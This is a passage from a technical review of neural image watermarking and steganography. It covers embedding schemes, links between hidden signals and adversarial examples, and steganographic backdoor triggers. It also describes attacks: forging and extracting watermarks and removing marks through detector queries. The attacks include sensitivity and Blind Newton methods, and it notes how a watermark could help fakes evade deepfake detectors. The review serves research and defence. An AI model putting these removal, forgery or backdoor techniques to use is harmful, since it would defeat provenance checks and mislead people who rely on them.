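To isolate the effect of the features, Fernandez and colleagues compared a self-supervised and a supervised version of ResNet-50, a common image network, on 1,000 photographs at 40 dB and a false-alarm rate of one in a million. The detector found these shares of the marks:

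| Change to the marked image | Self-supervised | Supervised |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 25° | 97% | 54% |
| Crop to a tenth of the area | 39% | 6% |
| Blur | 99% | 4% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 81% | 20% |
| Phone screenshot | 76% | 18% |

The result for blur exaggerates the advantage, because only the self-supervised network's training included blurred pictures. But neither network's training included JPEG compression or screenshots, and the self-supervised features still preserved about four times as many marks in those tests.

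Fernandez and colleagues compared their method with the 2020 scheme at that scheme's own settings. Detection rose from about 30% to 100% after a 25-degree rotation, and from about 10% to 100% after a crop to half the area. The features can't explain all of this improvement, because the 2020 scheme, reimplemented with an ordinary VGG19, also detected every mark after the crop, though only 27% after the rotation.

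The cone only shows that a mark is present. To hide k bits, the owner draws k secret directions a₁, …, aₖ at right angles to one another, and the decoder reads each bit from the side on which the features fall:

bit i = sign(φ(x)·aᵢ)

With the bits mᵢ written as +1 or −1, the embedder minimises

(1/k) · Σᵢ max(0, μ − mᵢ · (φ(x′)·aᵢ))

Each term becomes zero once the features lie on the correct side of their boundary by a margin μ, which serves the same purpose as κ in Carlini and Wagner's attack.

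With a 30-bit message at 40 dB, the decoder misread 0.1% of the bits in untouched images, 3.3% after a 25-degree rotation and 21% after JPEG compression at quality 50. Those rates are too high for a message without error correction, since even the rotation left at least one wrong bit in 43% of images. A disproportionate share of the errors occurred in photographs with little texture, which offer few places to hide a change.

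### Labels as message bits

In *Evasion Attack STeganography* (2021), Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues used a classifier's labels as the message. The sender runs a targeted attack on an image until the network gives it the chosen labels, and the receiver runs the same network on the image to read them. The network serves as the secret key.

Choosing one label out of 1,000 conveys only about 10 bits. To get more, Ghamizi and colleagues cut off the classifier's last layer and turned each of the remaining outputs into a separate yes-or-no label. The attack then had to set 410 or 1,024 labels at once and often got stuck, so the researchers added random noise at each step and chose cover images whose labels already resembled the message. An error-correcting code fixes the remaining mistakes but shortens the message that fits. If the attack sets a share s of the labels correctly, the code leaves room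 for (2s − 1) times the original number of bits, which is zero when s is one half.

The "87% recovery rate under jpeg compression" reported in their abstract is the best result, and the average was 77%. This rate measures how many of the network's labels stayed the same after compression, whether or not they matched the message. The 87% was measured with changes of up to 8 grey levels. At that limit, the attack wrote an average of 50.7% of a 410-bit message correctly and 58.6% at best, while guessing would get 50%. If compression flips right and wrong bits equally often, even the two best results combined leave only about 56% of the message correct.

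Those tests used 32 × 32 pixel pictures, which have little room for 410 bits. Allowing changes of any size raised the average to 78%, but the pictures no longer resembled the originals. On 256 × 256 pixel photographs, the attack set 74% of 1,024 labels correctly with almost no visible change, enough for about 500 usable bits. By the same estimate as before, about 64% of the labels would still match the message after compression at quality 50. The method can hide a short message, but the evidence for its robustness is much weaker than the abstract suggests.

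### Fixed decoders with an output for every pixel

The number of labels limits how much such a scheme can hide. Kishore, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fixed Neural Network Steganography*, removed this limit with a small decoder network that outputs several bits for every pixel. The sender solves

minimise H(F(x′), m) subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

where F is the decoder, m the message and H the cross-entropy, which falls as the decoder's outputs approach the right bits. At three bits per pixel, an image of 256 × 256 pixels holds about 197,000 bits, and the sender has to get all of them right together. Kishore and colleagues used L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates the curvature of the loss from earlier gradients. After every few steps they clipped the changes back to the limit ε.

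The decoder can even be an untrained network with random weights. The sender and receiver then need to share only its architecture and the random seed that generates the weights. Small coordinated changes to the input still control the network's output, even though an untrained network can't have blind spots left by a limited training set. This fits the explanation that networks are sensitive because many small effects add up, although the changes here are often larger than those in a typical attack.

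Kishore and colleagues report that the method reliably recovers every bit when hiding up to three bits per pixel. This makes it practical to encrypt the hidden message, since a single wrong bit can ruin an encrypted message. As an example, they replaced the faces in a photograph with computer-generated ones and hid the encrypted originals in the same picture, so that only people with the key could restore them.

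The hidden messages are fragile, though. In *Learning Iterative Neural Optimizers for Image Steganography*, Chen, Kishore and Weinberger (2023) tested a version designed to resist JPEG compression. At one bit per pixel and a fairly mild JPEG quality of 80, it still got 32% of the bits wrong. A neural steganalyser detected 73–99% of the standard method's images. Adding the steganalyser's output to the sender's loss cut the detection rate to 7–14% at up to three bits per pixel, but lowered the PSNR to about 22 dB.

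If the decoder is a public network, anyone can read the message. In *Securing Fixed Neural Network Steganography*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2023) aimed for a solution that, unlike ordinary encryption, would tolerate a few wrong bits. In their scheme, the key generates a random number for every pixel value, and the receiver adds these numbers to the image before running the network. The sender optimises the image so that the network outputs the message with the right key, and adds penalties if the message also appears with a wrong key or none. These penalties must be weighted carefully so that about half the bits are wrong without the key, because if every bit were wrong, anyone could recover the message by flipping them all. Luo and colleagues report that the scheme prevents unauthorised reading and gives better-looking images than earlier fixed-network methods.

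### Training an encoder and a decoder together

All of these schemes solve a new optimisation problem for every image. Zhu, Kaplan and colleagues (2018) had already avoided this in *HiDDeN*. They reasoned that if tiny perturbations can make a network output a wrong class, similar perturbations should be able to carry useful information. They trained an encoder network to produce the perturbation and a decoder network to read it. After training, the encoder marks an image in a single pass. Its perturbation depends on both the image and the message, unlike a universal perturbation, which is the same for every image.

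A third network, the adversary, tries to tell marked images from unmarked ones. The encoder and decoder minimise the average of

‖m − m̂‖²/L + λ₁ · ‖x − x′‖²/N + λ₂ · log(1 − A(x′))

The first term counts errors in the decoded message m̂, which has L bits. The second measures the change to the image's N pixel values. In the last term, A(x′) is the probability the adversary assigns to the image being unmarked, so the loss falls when the encoder fools the adversary. Without the adversary, the marked images had visible flaws.

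Zhu and colleagues inserted noise layers between the encoder and the decoder to damage the image during training. These layers crop the image, blur it, or replace some of its pixels with those from the original image. JPEG compression was harder to include because it rounds numbers, and rounding has no useful gradient. They imitated it by deleting the fine detail that JPEG mostly discards.

Training on simulated JPEG compression helped against real compression. With 30 bits hidden in images of 128 × 128 pixels, a model trained without noise layers did no better than chance after JPEG compression at quality 50, while one trained on simulated JPEG read 85% of the bits correctly. But the more robust models changed the images much more. The PSNR for brightness fell from 44.6 dB without noise layers to 30.1 dB with simulated JPEG and 33.6 dB with all the kinds of damage combined.

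Fernandez and colleagues compared their own scheme, which embeds the message by optimisation through DINO, with published results for HiDDeN, using the same image size and message length at 33 dB. Neither scheme did better in every test. After JPEG compression, HiDDeN misread 23% of the bits and the DINO scheme misread 16%, although it had no JPEG training. After a crop to a tenth of the area, HiDDeN made no errors and the DINO scheme misread 45%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. On larger images, the DINO scheme's error rate fell without retraining, to 4% after JPEG compression and 18% after the crop.

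### False alarms, keys and distortion

Vukotić and colleagues made three criticisms of HiDDeN and a similar scheme, some of which have held up better than others. They said the schemes couldn't guarantee a false-alarm rate, had no secret key that the owner could renew, and distorted images heavily with no simple way to control the distortion.

False alarms are the easiest to deal with. Vukotić and colleagues point out that HiDDeN detects fewer than 10% of marks after JPEG compression at quality 90 or below. In that calculation, a mark is detected only if the whole message is recovered, but a test for the mark's presence can tolerate some wrong bits. Suppose the owner expects a particular 30-bit message and accepts up to six wrong bits. A decoder that reads 85% of bits correctly would then find about 85% of the marks if its errors were independent, and random bits would pass about once in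 1,400 trials.

The random-key argument also applies here, even if clean images do not decode to random bits. If the owner draws the expected message at random, the number of its bits that match the decoder's output for any fixed image has the same distribution as the number of heads in fair coin tosses. As with the cone, the guarantee is an average over the owner's random choice. A message drawn this way cannot carry other information.

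The missing key is a more serious problem. The expected message is a poor secret, because anyone who has the decoder can read it from a marked image and write it into others. The decoder's weights can act as a key if they stay private. When Zhu and colleagues gave a steganalyser the exact model, it recognised marked images with 98% accuracy. When the steganalyser had only five models trained in the same way from different random seeds, its accuracy on a sixth was 50%, the same as guessing. But changing this key requires a new training run, whereas the owner of a secret cone only has to draw another direction. Many recent detectors still have no key, as Gesny and Giboulot complain.

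Distortion is no longer a general problem. In *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models*, Rebuffi, Tran and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder and decoder for 64-bit messages in 512 × 512-pixel images. The marked images had an average PSNR of 43.5 dB, and the decoder read an average of 97.8% of the bits correctly across a range of edits. The owner can control the watermark's strength by adjusting a factor that multiplies the perturbation. Part of the improvement over HiDDeN comes from the larger images, which have 16 times as many pixels for about twice as many bits.

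The same work also embeds the mark in the compressed representation that an image generator turns into pixels. This makes marking up to 20 times faster, though average accuracy drops to 95.2%. Rebuffi and colleagues can then train the generator to produce marked images, so that users of an open model can't switch off the watermark by deleting a line of code. But this makes a compromised mark harder for the owner to replace, because the generator's weights contain one fixed message and changing it means retraining them.

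### Is per-image optimisation still in use?

Industry now prefers trained encoders and decoders, according to Rebuffi and colleagues. One likely reason is that embedding through a fixed network is slow, especially for long messages. Vukotić and colleagues estimated that embedding this way takes about 20 times as long as detection, because every step needs a forward and a backward pass.

Chen and colleagues combined the two approaches. They trained a network to act as the optimiser. At each step it receives the cover, the current perturbation and the gradient, and outputs the next change. Because it has practised on many images, it needs about 10 steps where a standard optimiser may need hundreds or thousands. On a set of landscape and other scenic photographs, with three bits per pixel, they measured:

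| Method | Wrong bits | PSNR | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| SteganoGAN, a trained encoder and decoder | 13.7% | 21.4 dB | 0.08 s |
| L-BFGS with SteganoGAN's decoder, as in Kishore and colleagues | 0.10% | 22.9 dB | 44 s |
| Learned optimiser | 0.002% | 30.2 dB | 0.32 s |
| Learned optimiser, then L-BFGS | 0.00% | 29.6 dB | 6.6 s |

The learned optimiser has to be trained together with its own decoder, so it loses the original advantage of fixed networks. But the last row shows that optimising each image separately still removes errors that a trained network leaves.

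Researchers in steganography also continue to use the method without a trained encoder. Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RFNNS*, hide one picture in another by running 1,500 optimisation steps through a fixed decoder. A shared key generates the decoder's random weights, so the two parties can renew the decoder without training. The sender changes only blocks with complex texture and simulates compression, noise and other damage during the optimisation. Cheng and colleagues report that, after common kinds of damage, the recovered pictures were on average 23% closer in structure to the originals than those from the best earlier fixed-network method.

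Much of the design depends on both parties generating the same cover image from a shared text-to-image model, key and prompt. The receiver subtracts this cover from the image that arrives, so the decoder only has to read the perturbation. This suits two people who plan their communication in advance, but the method can't mark an existing photograph for a detector that has never seen the original.

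## Perturbations that carry a signal and also change a classifier's answer

A single faint change to an image can carry a message that one network can decode and also change another network's answer. Researchers have built some of these perturbations deliberately and found others by accident. These cases help show whether hidden signals and adversarial examples work for the same reason. They also matter in practice, because a mark may change the answers of other recognition systems that later process the image.

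### A network that hid its own input

CycleGAN is a method for translating pictures from one style to another, such as aerial photographs into maps. It trains two networks together: F turns a photograph into a map, and G turns a map into a photograph. Two further networks check that the results look realistic. The training also penalises

‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖

where x is a photograph and y is a map, so a picture translated there and back should return unchanged. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained the model on about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps and noticed that the round trip worked too well. A pattern of black dots on a white roof came back almost perfectly, although the map in between showed the roof as plain grey. Many different photographs fit the same map, so F must have hidden the missing details in it.

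To find the hidden signal, Chu and colleagues added noise to the map before passing it to G. Noise of about three grey levels damaged the recovered photograph nearly as much as far stronger noise, and JPEG compression destroyed it. Noise that varied smoothly from pixel to pixel did little harm. Most of the information was therefore in faint, rapid changes between neighbouring pixels (high-frequency detail).

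They also edited a tree into a photograph in two different places and recorded how each edit changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, G produced both trees. But adding the same change to a different map did not always produce a tree.

Finally, they attacked G by searching for a map y that minimises ‖G(y) − x*‖, where x* is any photograph the attacker chooses. An invisible change to almost any map was enough. CycleGAN's training objective is nearly the same, except that F supplies the change and G adapts to it. The change needed for a successful attack shrank as training went on.

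In CycleGAN, the generator G can read the hidden signal because it reacts to invisible changes in its input, and this also makes it vulnerable to attack. This doesn't explain why ordinary classifiers are vulnerable, because their training doesn't reward reacting to invisible changes, as CycleGAN's does.

### Universal perturbations and hidden pictures

A universal adversarial perturbation is a single pattern that makes a classifier misread most images. The attacker looks for a pattern v that solves

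maximise the average of L(M(x + v), y) over many images, subject to ‖v‖∞ ≤ ε

where M is the classifier, L its loss and y the correct label of image x. The search resembles projected gradient descent, but each step averages the gradients over a batch of images. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Through the Lens of Deep Steganography*, allowed changes of up to 10 grey levels and fooled five well-known classifiers on 86% to 94% of images.

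They compared this attack with a form of deep hiding, in which trained networks hide one picture inside another. The encoder turns the secret picture into a perturbation without seeing the cover, so the sender can add it to any photograph. The covers changed by an average of 2.4 grey levels per pixel, and the decoder recovered the secrets with an average error of 3.5. In both tasks, the network's output depends mostly on the perturbation, even though the photograph is much stronger.

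A universal perturbation works as a signal on its own. The decoder could read the secret from the perturbation alone, but it also needed the cover when the encoder had fitted the perturbation to that cover. Universal and image-specific attacks differed in a similar way. In the deeper layers of the classifier VGG19, the features of an image attacked with a universal perturbation had a cosine similarity of about 0.75 to those of the perturbation alone. For perturbations made for one image, the similarity stayed near zero.

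Zhang, Benz and colleagues explain both tasks by frequency. Natural photographs consist mostly of low frequencies, so a high-frequency signal is easy to separate from them. When they used a cover of random noise, which is full of high frequencies, the error in the recovered secret rose from 3.5 to 98 grey levels. In another test, they replaced the encoder with a rule that divided the secret picture by ten. A decoder trained for this rule could restore the picture from the perturbation alone, but not after they had added the perturbation to a photograph.

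One test of the classifier used hybrid images, which combined the low frequencies of one photograph with the high frequencies of another. People mainly see the first photograph in these hybrids, but VGG19 gave the label of the second for 20.4% of them and the label of the first for only 0.5%. The comparison somewhat favours high frequencies, because the first photograph kept only about 20 × 20 Fourier coefficients and was very blurred. VGG19 recognised the blurred photographs only 10.6% of the time even when they were shown alone.

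Filtering the perturbations gave more direct evidence. Smoothing them reduced success in both tasks, but removing the low frequencies from a universal perturbation only reduced its success on VGG19 from 94.4% to 90.1%.

Zhang, Benz and colleagues ranked 1,000 image classes by how often the attack succeeded and by the error in the hiding task. The two rankings had a cosine similarity of 0.74, but two unrelated rankings of that length would score about 0.75 unless the ranks were first centred on zero. They describe their result as a high correlation and don't mention centring the ranks. Their examples are more convincing. A targeted attack succeeded only about 40% of the time on the most resistant classes, which have repetitive fine patterns, such as peacock feathers. It always succeeded on the least resistant, such as plain white washbasins.

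They also trained the hiding network to make one perturbation do both jobs, by adding a small reward for misclassification to its loss. The perturbation fooled the five classifiers on 85% to 96% of images, and the decoder recovered the secret picture with an error of 9 to 14 grey levels. The two goals are therefore compatible, although the hidden picture is recovered less accurately.

The frequency explanation covers only universal perturbations. Other researchers have made image-specific adversarial examples from low frequencies. The explanation also identifies the signals that a classifier reacts to, but doesn't explain why training makes the classifier react so strongly.

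### Adversarial perturbations as features

One answer is that these faint signals are useful. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that photographs contain patterns that people can't see but that do indicate what the picture shows. A classifier trained only for accuracy will use them. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if

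E[y · f(x)] > 0

which means that it points to the correct class on average. It is robust if it still does so after the worst perturbation δ that the attacker may make:

E[min y · f(x + δ)] > 0, with the minimum over all allowed δ

A non-robust feature passes the first test but fails the second. On this view, an attacker fools the classifier by adding non-robust features of another class to the image.

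Ilyas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each training image, they chose a class at random, perturbed the image until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and changed the label to match. To a person, nearly all of the results look mislabelled. A new network trained on them classified 63.3% of ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, every image of a given class received the same wrong label, so learning from the visible content would lead to wrong answers. A network trained on these images still got 43.7% right.

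The perturbation therefore carries a message, the target class, and a network that has had no contact with the attacked one can learn to decode it. This also helps explain transferability, since networks trained on similar photographs learn similar features. Ilyas and colleagues found that the original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the types of network that had learned most from the mislabelled images.

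They acknowledge that there may be other causes. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment with similar results, 62.0% and 33.4%, but also found many adversarial examples that don't use such features, which they call adversarial bugs. To identify these bugs, they trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights. A perturbation that uses real features of the data should affect all the copies, while a bug affects only the attacked network.

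With a limit of one grey level, 64% of the successful attacks changed the copies' outputs by less than a tenth of the usual difference between the two classes. With a limit of eight grey levels, only 0.2% did. Crawford and colleagues then repeated the mislabelling experiment with perturbations designed not to transfer, and the new networks did no better than guessing. After small random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes, 86% of images with these perturbations regained the correct label, whereas 95% of ordinary adversarial images kept the attacker's label.

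*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions more broadly whether non-robust features are as useful as ordinary ones. If they were, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone.

Features of the data also cannot explain the untrained decoders in the previous section, which never learned from a photograph. Most likely, adding up many small changes is enough to make a network steerable, and training determines which changes it classifies as a dog or an ostrich. The cause would then be partly shared, but none of these experiments tests this directly.

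### Logos and face protection

Some designed perturbations work on a model that has already finished training. Jia and Cao (2020), in *Adv-watermark*, used visible logos and text, such as a university's emblem, to fool image classifiers. The attack blends the logo into the photograph:

new pixel = (α · logo pixel + (255 − α) · photo pixel) / 255

An evolutionary search chooses the logo's opacity α and position. It tries many combinations and keeps those that most reduce the classifier's probability for the correct class, so it needs no gradients. In one test on 1,000 photographs, with a conference logo scaled to a quarter of the image, about 60% of the attacks on the classifier ResNet101 succeeded.

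The logo shows people who owns the picture, and it may also stop software from recognising what is in it. But α was between 100 and 200, so the logo partly covered the photograph. Jia and Cao's heat maps show that the logo disturbs the regions the classifier relies on most. The attack may therefore work largely because the logo hides important parts of the picture, and it is weak evidence of a link between invisible watermarks and adversarial examples.

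*CMUA-Watermark* (2021) describes an invisible universal perturbation for photographs of faces. If someone runs a protected photograph through a face-editing network, the result is visibly distorted. One version succeeded at least 99.9% of the time on three editing networks and 87% of the time on a fourth. Despite its name, the pattern carries no message that could identify the owner.

### Signals that act during training

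A perturbation can also affect what a model learns. In a backdoor attack, someone adds a trigger to part of the training data and gives those images a chosen label. The finished model then works normally until the trigger appears, when it outputs that label. (Backdoors can also help an owner prove that a model was copied, a use that a later section covers.)

Early backdoor triggers were visible patterns. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (2019) hides text in the images instead. Longer text was easier for the model to learn but easier for people to notice. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020) uses a trained steganographic encoder, similar to HiDDeN's, to write a string that represents the target label. The encoder produces different noise for every image, so a defender can't look for one repeated pattern. *GhostEncoder*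 (2023) extends the method to networks that learn without labels, where any fixed string can serve as the trigger. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025) applies similar triggers to models inside phone apps.

These perturbations carry a message and change the classifier's answer, but only because the attacker trained the classifier to respond to them. They do not show that an untampered classifier responds to steganographic signals.

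Data owners can use a similar effect for protection. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reversible Unlearnable Examples*, add a watermark to each image in a dataset, followed by a faint pattern that is the same for every image in a class. The pattern prevents useful training, and authorised users receive a copy so that they can subtract it. To create the patterns, Wang and colleagues train a network on the protected images, then hold it fixed and adjust the perturbations to minimise

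H = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ

where pⱼ is the network's probability for class j. H is low when the network is confident. They average the perturbations within each class and repeat the process. A network trained on these images learns to recognise the patterns instead of the objects.

Changes of up to four grey levels to photographs from 100 classes reduced the average accuracy of five types of network from 72.8% to 6.8%. Subtracting the patterns raised it to 72.2%. Wang and colleagues attribute the remaining loss to the watermark. But accuracy after subtraction was lower for stronger patterns, down to 71.3% for 16 grey levels, so the watermark is probably not the only cause.

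The watermark and the pattern interfere with each other. In one test, adding the pattern raised the share of misread watermark bits from 0.39% to 7.51%. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a second decoder on images that contain the pattern, and accept a claim of ownership if either decoder finds the right message. The error rate was then about 0.2% with or without the pattern. They also tried putting the watermark and the pattern in separate halves of each image, but this weakened the protection, raising accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 11% to 44%.

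The experiments also show that perturbations can affect training differently from how they affect a finished model. When Wang and colleagues used Jia and Cao's logos to protect training images, accuracy fell only to 58.2%. Ordinary adversarial perturbations worked much better, reducing accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90% to 18%. This fits the argument of Ilyas and colleagues. If a perturbation contains useful features of one class but the image keeps the label of another, the network learns to associate those features with the wrong class.

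Unauthorised users can partly undo the protection. JPEG compression at quality 75 brought accuracy on CIFAR-10 back up to 39%, even though Wang and colleagues had simulated compression when creating the patterns. Repeating one pattern across a class should also make it vulnerable to the averaging attack described earlier, which their robustness tests don't include.

### Side effects on deepfake detectors

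Ordinary watermarks can affect a recognition system that nobody meant to influence. Wu, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Watermarks Bugs for Deepfake Detectors?*, added three existing neural watermarks to real and computer-generated faces and ran three deepfake detectors on them. The detectors caught these shares of the fakes:

| Watermark | Xception | EfficientNet | CNND |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.8% | 52.7% | 27.9% |
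| MBRS | 17.5% | 45.3% | 23.4% |
| FaceSigns | 10.9% | 38.6% | 23.1% |
| SepMark | 15.3% | 28.3% | 24.1% |

Accuracy on real faces stayed above 98% in every case. Wu and colleagues suggest that a detector looks for traces of forgery and classifies an image as real if it finds none. A watermark that overlaps with those traces would then make a fake look real.

The direction of the effect is consistent, but these detectors were already unreliable and also reacted strongly to other changes. JPEG compression made EfficientNet label almost every face as fake and lowered CNND's detection rate to 18.1%, further than any watermark did. The results show that a watermark can disturb a fragile detector, but not that watermarks are especially harmful.

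Their remedy, AdvMark, makes the side effect useful by retraining the watermark's encoder and decoder. It adds the detector's classification error to the usual losses for visible change and misread bits, and leaves the detector unchanged. Wu and colleagues report that the new watermarks improve detection, including by detectors that weren't part of the training. The encoder receives no label when it marks a new image, so whether it pushes the detector towards "real" or "fake" has to depend on the image itself. A forger could train the same system with the labels reversed, and the resulting watermark would help fakes pass as real.

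### When robust training makes a watermark easier to copy

Zhang, Dong and colleagues found in *Training robust watermarking model may hurt authentication!* (2026) that robust training, with noise layers like HiDDeN's, can make a watermark easier to steal. Authentication, the check for whether an image contains a particular user's secret message, still recognises genuine images after robust training but is easier to fool with forged ones.

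In this scenario, a company marks images for its users, each of whom has a secret 100-bit message. The attacker can use the marking service like any other customer and already possesses at least one image that was marked for the victim. The attacker filters that image to estimate the original, then subtracts the estimate from the marked image. The residual contains much of the watermark.

In a forgery attack, the attacker adds this residual to another picture. Averaging residuals from several of the victim's images improves the result. In an extraction attack, the attacker works out the message one bit at a time. The attacker has the service mark a clean image twice, once with the bit set to 0 and once with it set to 1, and keeps the value whose residual is closer to the victim's. Recovering the whole message takes fewer than 200 requests.

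Zhang, Dong and colleagues tested HiDDeN and StegaStamp, another trained watermarking scheme, on general photographs and on faces. Averaged over the two kinds of picture, these shares of the victim's bits were correct:

| Attack and scheme | Ordinary training | Robust training | Robust training with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction, StegaStamp | 79.5% | 97.5% | 80.5% |
| Extraction, HiDDeN | 65.0% | 67.5% | 64.5% |
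| Forgery, StegaStamp | 75.1% | 99.5% | 94.9% |
| Forgery, HiDDeN | 56.0% | 57.4% | 56.9% |

The forgery results use 30 images from each victim, and guessing would score 50%. Robust training raised the average over both schemes from 72.3% to 82.5% for extraction and from 65.6% to 78.4% for forgery, but almost all of the increase came from StegaStamp. Each extraction result for one scheme and one kind of picture is a whole percentage, as it would be if it came from a single 100-bit message. If so, HiDDeN's small increase could easily be due to chance.

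Zhang, Dong and colleagues attribute the leak to robust training, which makes the encoder put more of the message into the residual and makes the decoder better at reading damaged copies, including forged ones. StegaStamp's residual also works on almost any picture, much like a universal perturbation.

The remedy is an additional loss that trains the encoder to keep the message readable in the marked image but not in the residual. It restored StegaStamp's extraction rate almost to its level before robust training, but it hardly improved resistance to forgery. A forged StegaStamp image still had about 95 of its 100 bits correct, enough to pass any practical check.

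## Finding the decision boundary by asking the detector

An oracle attack on a watermark needs only a detector that outputs yes or no. Kalker, Linnartz and van Dijk (1998), in *Watermark estimation through detector analysis*, pointed out that many business plans for watermarking give the public access to such a detector. They asked whether an attacker could learn the secret from its outputs, and how much work that would take. Researchers working on image classifiers studied the same question about twenty years later and arrived at several of the same methods.

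### From answers to a direction

An attacker learns almost nothing from a detector's answers about images far from its decision boundary. If the attacker brightens one pixel of a clearly marked photograph, the answer stays "yes". Cox and Linnartz introduced the sensitivity attack in 1997 to get around this. The attacker first damages the marked image until the detector can only just find the mark. The damaged image can look terrible because the attacker uses it only for measurements. A small change can flip the answer near the boundary, so the attacker tests small changes one by one and notes which ones flip it. The attacker then combines these changes and applies them to the undamaged marked image at the smallest strength that removes the mark.

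An attacker can find the boundary with few queries. The attacker takes the marked image and a ruined copy without a detectable mark, submits the blend halfway between them, keeps the half of the interval in which the detector's answer changes, and repeats. Each query halves the interval, so ten queries narrow a range of 256 grey levels to a quarter of a level.

Once an attacker has found the decision boundary of the linear detector described earlier, recovering its secret pattern w of +1s and −1s takes about n queries for an image with n pixels. From a point just on the marked side of the threshold, the attacker raises pixel i by a small step s, which changes the correlation c by s·wᵢ/n. If wᵢ is −1, c drops below the threshold and the mark is no longer detected, but if wᵢ is +1, it still is. One query per pixel therefore reveals the whole pattern, so a 256 × 256 image takes 65,536 queries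 plus the few needed to find the boundary. No attack can reliably recover the full pattern with fewer than n queries, because the pattern consists of n independent coin tosses and each answer provides at most one bit.

If the pattern w can take any real values, knowing their signs is not enough. Every point y on the boundary satisfies y·w = τ, where τ is the threshold, and n such equations with independent y determine w up to its scale. *New sensitivity analysis attack* (2005) gives a similar bound, n + 1, for a non-iterative attack on spread-spectrum watermarks. Finding each boundary point by binary search takes several queries. El Choubassi and Moulin, in *Joint Detection-Estimation Games for Sensitivity Analysis Attacks*, count K queries for each of L boundary points, or KL in total. Each extra search step halves the error until rounding and other noise prevent further improvement. After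 that, the attacker has to repeat measurements, and the variance of the error falls only in inverse proportion to their number.

A designer can increase the number of measurements an attacker needs by using a detector that is slightly mismatched to the images it tests. In one example from El Choubassi and Moulin, such a detector reveals about an eighth as much information per measurement as the most accurate one. For a signal of 2,048 samples, their bound on the detector's error rate rises from about one in 1.6 million to one in 700,000. This loss of accuracy is small for the protection gained, but an attacker can overcome that protection by making about eight times as many measurements.

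### Partial knowledge and random directions

An attacker who only wants to erase the mark doesn't need the whole pattern. With m of the n values known, the attacker can change just those pixels, each by n/m times as much as before. The total squared change then grows by a factor of n/m, and the PSNR falls by

10 · log₁₀(n/m) decibels

below the best possible result. Knowing a quarter of the pattern costs 6 dB, and knowing a hundredth costs 20 dB. The calculation assumes a flat boundary, but it turns out to be a useful guide to real attacks.

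Testing single pixels is also delicate. In a 256 × 256 image, one pixel moved by one level shifts the correlation by 1/65,536, so the attacker has to sit almost exactly on the boundary. One of Kalker's attacks, which Quiring describes, changes all the pixels at once. The attacker adds a random pattern uᵢ of equal positive and negative steps to a boundary point and records νᵢ = +1 if the detector still finds the mark and −1 if it doesn't. The estimate of the right direction is

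m = Σ νᵢuᵢ

The method sums the patterns, reversing the signs of those that disagree with the watermark, so every term leans slightly towards w and the random remainders gradually cancel. Each query now shifts the correlation by about 1/256 for a one-level step, which makes the method far more tolerant of an imprecise starting point. Quiring notes that it can also defeat detectors that answer at random near the boundary, because most of the test points can lie outside the random zone.

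For a flat boundary, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and w after q queries is about

1 / √(1 + (π/2) · n/q)

With as many queries as pixels, the estimated pattern has a correlation of 0.62 with the true one, and removing the mark takes 4 dB more distortion than it would with perfect knowledge of the pattern. Ten times as many queries reduce this loss to 0.6 dB. Single-pixel tests would find the pattern exactly with one query per pixel, so the random method needs moderately more queries in exchange for its tolerance.

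### The Blind Newton Sensitivity Attack

These early attacks assume that the boundary is roughly flat. *The blind Newton sensitivity attack* (Comesaña, Pérez-Freire and Pérez-González, 2006) drops this assumption and requires no knowledge of the detection function. The attack can also forge a mark on an image that has none.

Its main device turns yes-or-no answers into a number. The attacker chooses a direction s, moves the marked image y along it, and uses a binary search to find where the mark disappears. The squared length of that move is D(s), and the attacker wants the direction with the smallest D. To find it, the attacker changes one component of s by a tiny δ, repeats the binary search and computes

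[∇D(s)]ᵢ ≈ (D(s + δeᵢ) − D(s)) / δ

where eᵢ is a step in component i alone. Doing this for every component gives the slope of D, and the attacker updates the direction:

sₖ₊₁ = sₖ − ξ · B⁻¹ · ∇D(sₖ)

Here ξ is the step length, which the attacker shortens until D falls, and B is a matrix that describes the curvature of D. Using B makes this a Newton method. For a 512 × 512 image, B would have 69 billion entries, so practical versions keep only its diagonal or leave B out.

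On a flat boundary, leaving it out does no harm. If G is the amount by which the marked image exceeds the threshold, then

D(s) = G²‖s‖² / (w·s)²

∇D(s) = (2G² / (w·s)²) · (s − (‖s‖² / (w·s)) · w)

A random direction s is nearly perpendicular to w, so w·s is small and the term with w dominates, typically by a factor of about √n. The slope therefore points almost exactly along the secret pattern, and a single update is nearly enough.

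A replication confirmed, partly by accident, that the attack's estimate of curvature often makes little difference to the final result. *Putting Reproducible Signal Processing into Practice* describes how a group in Siena rebuilt the attack from a written description by its inventors in Vigo. On random signals of 2,048 samples, the Siena version always converged in one step, whereas the published curves showed the original sometimes needing several. The original program had used a diagonal estimate of the curvature, which the description omitted. For three of the four watermarking schemes, this omission hardly affected the final result. For the fourth, JANIS, the two groups' results differed clearly, but when the Vigo group ran its own program without the curvature estimate, it got nearly the same figure as Siena.

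The method is not guaranteed to find the smallest change for every curved boundary. Quiring reports that it is optimal for convex boundaries and still gives suitable results on polynomial and fractal ones, because it follows their overall outline.

### Breaking a watermark in public

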